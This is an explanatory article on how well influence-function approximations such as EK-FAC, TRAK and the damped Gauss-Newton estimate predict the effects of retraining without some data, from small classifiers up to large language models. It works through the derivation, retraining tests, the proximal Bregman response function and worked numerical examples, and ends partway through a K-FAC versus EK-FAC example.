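# How faithful cheap approximations of influence functions remain as models grow large

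## What an influence estimate predicts and how retraining tests it

Training data attribution studies how a model's behavior depends on the examples it learned from. One of its oldest tools is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if a training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to check how much a single bad data point affected a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The exact formula takes too much computation for a large network, so people who apply it to language models use approximations that need less. These approximations do not always agree. To learn which ones to trust for which purposes, researchers retrain the model without some of its data and compare the actual change with each estimate.

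Developers usually turn to attribution to explain a particular output, such as a wrong answer or a fact the model should not know. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) lists questions this raises, including which training examples caused the prediction and which parts of the data made it better or worse. "Caused" is usually defined counterfactually, meaning that an example mattered to the extent that the model would have behaved differently without it.

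Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, three had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the other children, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. Influence scores revealed the problem, because for one misjudged child, the four remaining training children scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not reveal it, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child.

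The direct way to check such a finding is to delete the examples, retrain the model and measure what changed. This is called leave-out retraining, and it is the ground truth for attribution. The quantity measured is called the query, and it might be the loss on one test text or the probability of one answer. Every deletion requires a full training run, so testing each of a million examples separately would take a million runs. The influence function predicts the outcome of those runs from a single trained model.

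### The formula

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is low when the model gave high probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian is the square table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters change. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient is zero and the Hessian describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

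Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the derivation in a few lines. Write J(θ) for the average loss over N training examples, θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it, and L(z, θ) for the loss on one example z. Now reduce the weight of z by a small amount ε. Training then minimises

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ),

and setting ε = 1/N removes z altogether. At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient must again be zero:

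∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The implicit function theorem guarantees that, if the Hessian is invertible, this equation defines a smooth path of minima starting from θ̂. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where H is the Hessian of J at θ̂. The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a movement of the query f, and multiplying by 1/N extrapolates from a tiny reduction in weight to full removal:

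change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The predicted change in the query is 1/N times the query gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the example gradient. A positive value means that removing the example raises the query, so if the query is a test loss, the example was helping. Koh and Liang's scores have the opposite sign because they define influence by adding weight to the example instead of removing it. The example gradient gives the direction in which the parameters move when z is removed, and the inverse Hessian sets how far they move. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss is flat, the parameters can move far with little increase in the loss on the rest of the data.

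For example, suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, which is 4. Let the query be θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every number, so H is 1. The gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 will change θ by (1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

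| Number removed | Mean without it | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 4.25 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

Every prediction falls short by a fifth because the formula uses the Hessian for all five numbers, but removing one number also removes a fifth of the curvature. In this case, dividing each prediction by one minus the example's leverage, which is its own share in determining the fit, corrects the error. The leverage here is 1/5, and −1.2 / 0.8 gives exactly −1.5. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a version of the formula for logistic regression that includes this correction. With a thousand numbers, the uncorrected shortfall would be a tenth of one per cent.

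The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change in the data is small. These conditions hold for the mean but not for a neural network. A network's training loss has many minima, and the one that a run approaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers also stop training before the minimum, to save money or to avoid overfitting. Bae and colleagues note that if developers then remove an example and continue training from the final weights, much of the resulting change comes from the extra training. In their experiments on networks, influence estimates matched the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) better than they matched retraining. The PBRF is the result of a short, restrained adjustment of the trained model.

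Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the influence function formula also doesn't represent when an example appeared in training. A developer who pretrains a model on one dataset and fine-tunes it on another therefore cannot use the formula to separate the two stages. The formula also assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both stages.

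### Why large networks need shortcuts

According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill four exabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations.

Some of this computation is avoidable. The formula uses the inverse Hessian only in a product with a gradient, and iterative methods can approximate that product without forming the full matrix. Koh and Liang compute the product once for the query and reuse it for the whole dataset, taking its dot product with each training example's gradient. For a large language model, this still requires computing a gradient for every training text, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

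A Hessian can also lack a usable inverse. Away from a minimum, some of its curvatures may be zero or negative, and the formula then divides by zero or moves the parameters the wrong way. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, which has no negative curvatures under the usual loss functions. They then add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry, which is called damping. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that damping is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the trained parameters, so a damped estimate predicts the result of retraining with that penalty.

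Damping also changes which examples rank highest. A direction with curvature 1 has an inverse of 1, and damping of 0.01 barely alters it. A direction with curvature 0.001 has an inverse of 1,000, which the same damping cuts to about 91. Examples whose effect runs through such low-curvature directions therefore lose most of their score. Damping values vary widely in practice. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image classifier, while Bae and colleagues used 0.00000001 in their 2024 comparison of methods.

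In *dattri-LLM*, which describes a software library for attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) group the available methods by principle. EK-FAC keeps the influence formula but replaces the curvature matrix with a compact, layer-by-layer approximation that is practical to invert. TRAK treats the network as linear around its trained weights, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over several models. Gradient similarity leaves out curvature and scores an example by the dot product or cosine of its gradient with the query's. Representation similarity compares the network's internal activations on the example and the query, without using gradients. Unrolling differentiates through the steps of the training run, so it does not assume that training reached a minimum. Sampling methods train many models on random subsets of the data and fit scores to the outcomes. Park and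 colleagues found these methods accurate, but they can require tens of thousands of training runs.

### Three ways to retrain

All these methods give each training example a score. The scores are accurate to the extent that they predict the results of retraining, which can be done in more than one way.

One option is to measure the average effect over many new training runs. Two runs on identical data produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. This seed noise easily hides the effect of one missing example, so the experimenter trains many models with the example and many without it, then compares the averages. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, describes an experiment that took 2,550 runs, even though the training set had only 1,024 text sequences and the researchers tested the removal of just 50, chosen at random. For each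 of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one sequence missing from each. All runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, which removed some of the noise from each comparison.

The single-run removal test goes further by fixing all the randomness. The experimenter records one training run, then replays it with the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, minus the chosen example. Any difference at the end is the effect of that example on that run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the test and credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues. This definition removes the example from one update step, and the score is the final loss on the query without the example minus the final loss with it. Researchers call this one-example form trajectory-specific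 leave-one-out, or TSLOO.

Liu and colleagues ran the test on language models. They continued training each model for one pass over 512 sequences of 128 tokens, in batches of 32, for a total of 16 updates. They picked 50 sequences at random, repeated the training without each in turn, and measured how the loss changed on 64 held-out sequences. For each held-out sequence, they correlated the 50 predicted effects with the 50 measured ones, then averaged the correlations. Removing one sequence of 512 changes the loss very little, so they reduced noise by using full 32-bit arithmetic and turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Rounding and the unpredictable order of operations on graphics chips still add some noise. Deng and colleagues count these as errors that no attribution method can remove, though they found them small.

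The two tests answer different questions. A developer choosing data for the next model wants the average effect, since nobody knows yet which random run that model will be, while a developer investigating a deployed model wants the effect on that model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can close. The other is the variance of the outcome between runs, which comes from randomness in training rather than from the data, and which no method can predict. Fixing the randomness reduces this variance to zero. They also observe that averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds gives a perfect prediction of the average effect, but knowing the average effect does not reveal what happened in any one run.

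Removing examples one by one is slow, and each removal has a tiny effect. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the standard measure in the field, which is computed by removing many examples at once. Bae and colleagues (2024) used the following procedure.

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, each with the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train on each subset R times with different seeds, and average the query value over the R runs.
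3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. (The scores must count the effect of having an example, so a removal score changes sign.) The sum is the prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M measured values, and average the result over many queries.

The test requires M × R training runs, for M subsets and R seeds per subset. With 100 subsets, Bae and colleagues needed 500 runs for a small language model at five seeds per subset, and 2,000 for an image classifier at 20 seeds. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that using too few seeds pulls the score towards zero, so a poor score may reflect noisy retraining as well as a poor estimator. Using too few subsets also biases the score. On an image classifier, correcting for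 that bias made 32 subsets as informative as 96 had been.

Ilyas and Engstrom bring LDS closer to the single-run test by fixing all randomness and dropping as little as 1 per cent of the data. They find that even a very accurate linear estimate gets worse as the dropped fraction grows. Two LDS figures are therefore comparable only if they come from subsets of the same size and the same treatment of seeds.

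### Rankings, magnitudes and sums

Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists by ranking the numbers in each from smallest to largest and correlating the ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. In the table of five removals, the predicted and actual changes are in the same order, so the correlation is 1. If an estimator swapped two neighbours, Σd² would be 2 and the correlation would be 0.9.

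The predictions that scored a perfect 1 are all a fifth too small. Rank correlation ignores size, so an estimator could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still score 1, provided it were wrong by the same factor everywhere. This problem occurs in practice. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against real ones, the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

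The best evidence that influence estimates can rank effects well despite large errors in size comes from simple models. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups of examples that made up 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data. They made 1,700 groups per dataset and designed them to be hard cases, for instance by clustering similar examples or by collecting those with the most influence on one test point. The predicted effects were often far from the actual ones and usually too small, but the Spearman correlation between the two was between 0.89 and 0.99.

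The mean shows how this can happen. Removing any k of N numbers shifts it by exactly N/(N − k) times the predicted amount, so groups of the same size keep their order. In a model with many parameters, this factor can differ between groups of the same size, which can change their order. The influence formula uses the curvature of the full dataset for every group, so it greatly underestimates the effect of a group that supplies most of the curvature in some direction. Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples in which the agreement fails, but did not explain why it is so close on real datasets. They measured their correlations on convex models with a single minimum, so whether similar correlations hold for neural networks has to be tested.

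A developer who wants to know which documents to read first needs only a good ranking. To predict whether deleting those documents would change the model's answer, the developer also needs to estimate the size of the effect.

Predictions for groups rest on one more assumption, which is that the effect of removing several examples equals the sum of their separate effects. *Bergson* (2026), the paper for another attribution library, states it openly as the basis of the methods that the library implements. Park and colleagues explain where it comes from. Give each training example a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The influence function is the first-order approximation

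f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1),

which is a plain sum with one term per example. Any interaction between two examples would appear in the mixed second derivatives ∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, and a first-order formula leaves those out.

Removals can interact even in the mean of five numbers. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Removing 4 leaves it unchanged, and removing 10 lowers it by 1.5. Removing both lowers it by 2, more than the sum of the separate effects, because 4 is above the mean of 2.5 that remains once 10 is removed.

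Additivity is popular because it saves computation. To find the most influential set of a hundred examples, one takes the hundred highest scores instead of searching through combinations. According to the 2026 paper *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, sums over-count near-duplicates, so a list of top scores can fill up with copies of one page, each credited in full. Sums can also underestimate a group's effect. Koh and colleagues describe clusters in which removing one point hardly changes the model but removing all of them changes it a great deal, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

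This limits what LDS can reveal about an estimator. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that two training sets can have identical scores for every individual example and still respond quite differently when groups are removed. Suppose that a fact appears on two identical web pages and that a model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing either page alone has no effect. But about a quarter of random subsets that keep half the data will lack both pages, and the models trained on them will not know the fact. Scores that were exactly right for each page would fail to predict this, so the LDS would be low even though the estimator had made no mistake about either page.

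## Influence functions on small classifiers: from agreement to failure

Koh and Liang first tested the influence formula on a model that meets its assumptions. They trained a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, using 55,000 small images from the standard MNIST dataset. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, gave the loss a single minimum. They then chose a test image that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on the loss on that image, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones.

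For a query gradient v, H⁻¹v is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, because the gradient, Ht − v, is zero there. Koh and Liang found t by conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method that uses only products of H with a vector. Each product requires one pass over the training set. They also tried a faster procedure, now usually called LiSSA. It starts at t = v and repeatedly replaces t with v + (I − Hᵢ)t, where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn example. Once t stops changing on average, Ht equals v. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate estimates and used fewer draws in total than there were training images.

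The second test used a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its loss had negative curvature in some directions, so Koh and Liang added damping. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. But they measured the actual changes by removing each image and continuing for 30,000 steps from the trained weights (a warm start), rather than retraining from the initial weights (a cold start).

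### Agreement falls in larger networks

That small network was one of very few deep models on which anyone had checked influence estimates. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range, also with warm starts. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

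They then tested standard image networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with the smallest network at the top.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
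|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement falls steadily down both columns. Weight decay helps every network on MNIST, but three of the five did better without it on CIFAR-10, so it does not reliably improve agreement. Each number also comes from a single test image, and correlations for the small network on MNIST ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images with low scores instead of the most influential ones. A developer would notice this weakness when using the scores to filter a whole dataset, but not when reading only the top of the list.

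The largest experiment used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs and a network of 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then ran the same two extra passes over the data without removing any photographs. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. The extra training alone could therefore hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimates.

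### Problems with the comparison

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the way researchers ran these tests may have caused some of the apparent fragility. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests for the Iris experiment. Epifano and colleagues repeated it 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. However, they froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last, which is a convex problem much like logistic regression. Their version is therefore easier than one that retrains every layer.

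They also criticised the measures. Two plots both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, although the estimates matched the actual changes up to a scale factor in one and clearly did not in the other. During warm-start retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the network was leaving the minimum it had started from, in which case the run no longer measures a small change around that minimum.

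In their reply, Epifano and colleagues ran tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten repeats. Only a small fully connected network on MNIST showed a significant correlation, and agreement fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The group concluded that the tests were flawed but could not establish where or why they break down.

### Five parts of the gap

In 2022, Bae and colleagues offered an explanation for the gap between the influence estimate and cold-start retraining. They divided the gap into five parts by changing the retraining procedure one step at a time until it became the influence formula.

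1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the initial weights and retraining from the trained weights.
2. The proximity gap appears when warm-start retraining also penalises movement away from the trained weights, as damping does.
3. The non-convergence gap appears when the training loss gives way to an objective that the trained weights already minimise, so that nothing is left to learn except the removal.
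4. The linearisation error comes from replacing that last run with its first-order approximation.
5. The solver error comes from computing the approximation with an iterative method such as LiSSA.

For each model, the researchers removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The cold-start runs started from the original initial weights and kept the original batch order for the length of the original run, so different random starting weights cannot explain the gaps. They measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between tasks, so the numbers below can be compared across a row but not down a column.

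| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
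| Small language model, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps account for nearly all of the distance, although the proximity gap was negligible for AlexNet. Bae and colleagues call these three "gaps" and use "error" only for linearisation and the solver, because they see each gap as a difference between answers to different questions. The two errors were largest for the language model, a two-layer transformer, where they made up about 5 per cent of the sum of the five terms.

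The near-zero linearisation errors are weak evidence that the approximation is accurate. A restrained adjustment for one missing example barely changes a network's outputs, so even an estimate of no change would have a small absolute error. Correlations across the 20 removals are a better test.

Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a fully connected network on MNIST. More weight decay shrank every part of the discrepancy, which fits earlier findings on regularisation. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and depth had no strong effect, in contrast to what Basu and colleagues reported. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping made the solver more accurate but widened the proximity gap, so tuning damping alone can't remove the whole discrepancy. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

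### The proximal Bregman response function

The restrained adjustment that remains after the three gaps is the PBRF. Write θˢ for the trained weights, f(θ, xᵢ) for the network's output on training input xᵢ, and ε for the weight taken away from example z. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above the straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output yˢ:

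Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

For the squared loss ½(y − t)², this becomes ½(y − yˢ)². The old prediction yˢ replaces the true label t, so the network in effect trains on its own earlier predictions. The second term decreases as the loss on z rises, so minimizing it undoes part of what the network learned from z. The third is the damping penalty, which keeps the weights near θˢ.

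With ε = 0, θˢ minimises this objective exactly, even if training stopped early. The derivation of the influence formula therefore goes through with θˢ in place of a true minimum. The gradient of D with respect to the outputs is zero at θˢ, so the second derivatives of the network drop out of the Hessian and only the Gauss-Newton matrix G remains. The result is

dθ/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ),

which is the damped formula that people already use. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts it, the damped Gauss-Newton estimate is the exact influence for a different object. The derivation requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, but not in its weights.

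Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the measured changes in test loss on MNIST under three procedures. These are the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, unrelated lists would often show correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so the cold-start column is indistinguishable from no agreement. These removals were also random, whereas Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, tested the most influential examples, which are easier to rank. That probably partly explains why the earlier work reported much higher warm-start figures for small networks than the 0.35 here.

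### Matching the PBRF and missing retraining

An influence estimate can agree perfectly with the PBRF and still be wrong about cold-start retraining. Suppose one weight w affects the output on only one training example, whose loss is ½(w − 5)². Training moves w from 0 to 5 and fits the example exactly, so the example's gradient is now zero and the influence formula predicts that removing it won't change w. The damped PBRF also leaves w at 5. So does warm-start retraining, because the remaining examples have zero gradient with respect to w. Cold-start retraining without the example leaves w at its initial value of 0.

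With weight decay, retraining without the example would bring w to 0 from any starting point, and the warm-start gap would disappear. The problem can occur even with a convex loss, as it does here, because the loss has many minima once the example is removed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that influence estimates lose accuracy even in linear models when there are about as many parameters as examples, or more. For models such as logistic regression, it proposes the same leverage correction that fixed the estimate for the mean of five numbers.

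We can also use those five numbers, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, to show the effect of stopping early. The best θ is their mean, 4, but suppose training stops at θ = 3. The table compares retraining from there until convergence with the undamped PBRF and the influence estimate.

| Number removed | Change from retraining | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.75 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.25 | +0.2 |
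| 3 | +1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −1.75 | −1.4 |

Each change from retraining is 1.25 higher than the PBRF's, because retraining also completes the interrupted move towards the mean. When 4 is removed, the two changes have opposite signs. Continuing to train on all five numbers would have raised θ by 1. Subtracting that 1 from the retraining column gives +0.75, +0.5, +0.25, 0 and −1.5, the true effects of removal on a fully trained model.

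The ranking stays the same here because the extra training adds the same amount to every row. Koh and Liang had given a general version of this argument. If g is the gradient that remains when training stops, one Newton step (to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation) moves the weights by roughly −H⁻¹g plus the influence of the removed example. The first term is the same whichever example is removed. In a network that trains for thousands more steps, the extra movement may differ from run to run.

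Bae and colleagues tested whether influence estimates match warm-start retraining better once the effect of extra training is subtracted. They continued training once with all the data and once with one example left out, and took the difference. On four datasets, the Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence estimates was 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm-start retraining and 0.85 to 0.98 for the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Much of the mismatch with warm-start retraining therefore came from the extra training rather than from leaving out the example.

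### A rescue or a different question

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and so are not inherently fragile. This is convincing for the non-convergence gap. Nobody who asks what an example contributed wants the answer mixed with the benefit of longer training, so removing that benefit makes the comparison fairer.

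The warm-start and proximity gaps are harder to ignore. A hospital might want to know whether its model would have made a wrong prediction about a patient if certain records had never been collected. That is a question about cold-start retraining. The PBRF holds predictions on the other training data nearly fixed, so it suppresses any effect the records had by changing what the model learned from the rest.

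High agreement with the PBRF is also weak evidence about attribution, because the influence formula is the PBRF's derivative by construction. Agreement shows that the change is small enough to be treated as linear and that the solver works. This makes the PBRF a useful target for comparing approximations, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to evaluate EK-FAC. However, an approximation can agree closely with the PBRF and still fail to predict the results of retraining.

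Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, measured how long influence scores stay accurate as training continues. They computed the scores at a checkpoint, then continued training with one example's weight slightly reduced, keeping the batch order and all other randomness fixed. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, the scores accurately predicted the changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

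They explained the decline by bounding the distance between the original and altered runs. If S is the sum of the learning rates so far, the distance is at most

Cε S (1 + e^(2AS)),

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the weights. In their experiments the distance did grow exponentially. A first-order formula assumes that it stays proportional to ε, so the prediction expires as training continues, even without seed noise. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the results of a limited amount of fine-tuning, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

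In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) explicitly change the question from what an example contributed during training to how sensitive the finished model is to it. Someone who downloads a published model without its training code can measure only the second. They measure sensitivity by training the model further with and without the example, taking the difference in its result on the query, and averaging over random batch orders. Even on this local test, influence functions were not the most accurate method. Gradient similarity matched short further training better but became less accurate as training continued. Influence estimates were more stable but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best.

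Recent papers differ on how to view the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a way to formulate influence functions without their unrealistic assumptions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list the shift away from leave-one-out retraining as one theoretical reason influence functions may not work well for language models, but add that leave-one-out retraining is itself in doubt because it is so sensitive to randomness. Other researchers justify the formula through the distribution of models that different seeds produce.

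Some practical tasks, such as finding mislabelled data, need only the local answer. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a subset of MNIST and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. This influence tends to be high when the rest of the data contradict the label. Checking the 20 per cent of images with the highest PBRF scores found more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, and influence scores worked similarly well. A person can confirm each case by looking at the image, so the task doesn't require predicting how a retrained model would behave.

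Influence estimates can also be used to repair a single error in a finished model. Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, relabelled them with the right answer for the test case, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For sentiment classification, this corrected far more errors than using random examples with the same original label, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average. A match with the PBRF is not a substitute for retraining when deciding which data to leave out of the next model, or whether a model would know a fact if a document had never been in its training set, because both require a prediction about a new training run.

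## EK-FAC on language models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a network with more than about 300 million parameters. One obstacle was computing the product of the inverse curvature matrix and the query gradient. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA can need thousands of steps for every new query. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) to score training texts for a model with 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC needs one compute-intensive preparation per model, after which each query takes only a few matrix multiplications.

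### How EK-FAC approximates the inverse

EK-FAC works on linear layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters. A linear layer with M inputs and P outputs multiplies its input vector a by a P × M matrix of weights. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, the weight connecting input j to output i has the gradient gᵢaⱼ, so the M + P entries of a and g determine the gradients of all MP weights.

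The Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for these language models, contains the average products of these gradients. The entry for the weight from input j to output i and the weight from input l to output k is the average of aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ. To estimate the matrix, researchers run training texts through the model, sample each next word from the model's predictions, and compute g as if the sampled word were correct. Using the real next word would give a different matrix with less useful properties.

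EK-FAC then proceeds in five steps.

1. Set the entries for pairs of weights in different layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer, and each block has its own inverse.
2. Within a block, replace the average of aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ with the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of gᵢgₖ. The block becomes A ⊗ S, where A is an M × M matrix of input averages and S is a P × P matrix of gradient averages. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. Stopping here gives K-FAC, which James Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.
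3. Diagonalise A and S. This means finding the directions (eigenvectors) that each matrix only stretches, and the amounts by which it stretches them (eigenvalues). Pairing each input direction with each output direction gives the MP eigenvectors of the block, and their eigenvalues are the products of the two separate ones.
4. Keep these directions but refit the eigenvalues. The new eigenvalue for a direction is the average squared size of the layer's gradient along it.
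5. To apply the damped inverse, rotate the query gradient into these directions, divide each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotate back.

Written as a formula, with V for the query gradient of one layer arranged as a P × M table, the last step computes

Q_S [ (Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) / (Λ + λ) ] Q_Aᵀ,

where Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors, Λ contains the refitted eigenvalues, and the division is entry by entry.

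A small example shows why the fourth step helps. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. In 60 per cent of texts, only input 1 is active and only output 1 has a gradient. In the other 40 per cent, only input 2 is active and only output 2 has a gradient. All nonzero values are 1.

| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
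| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

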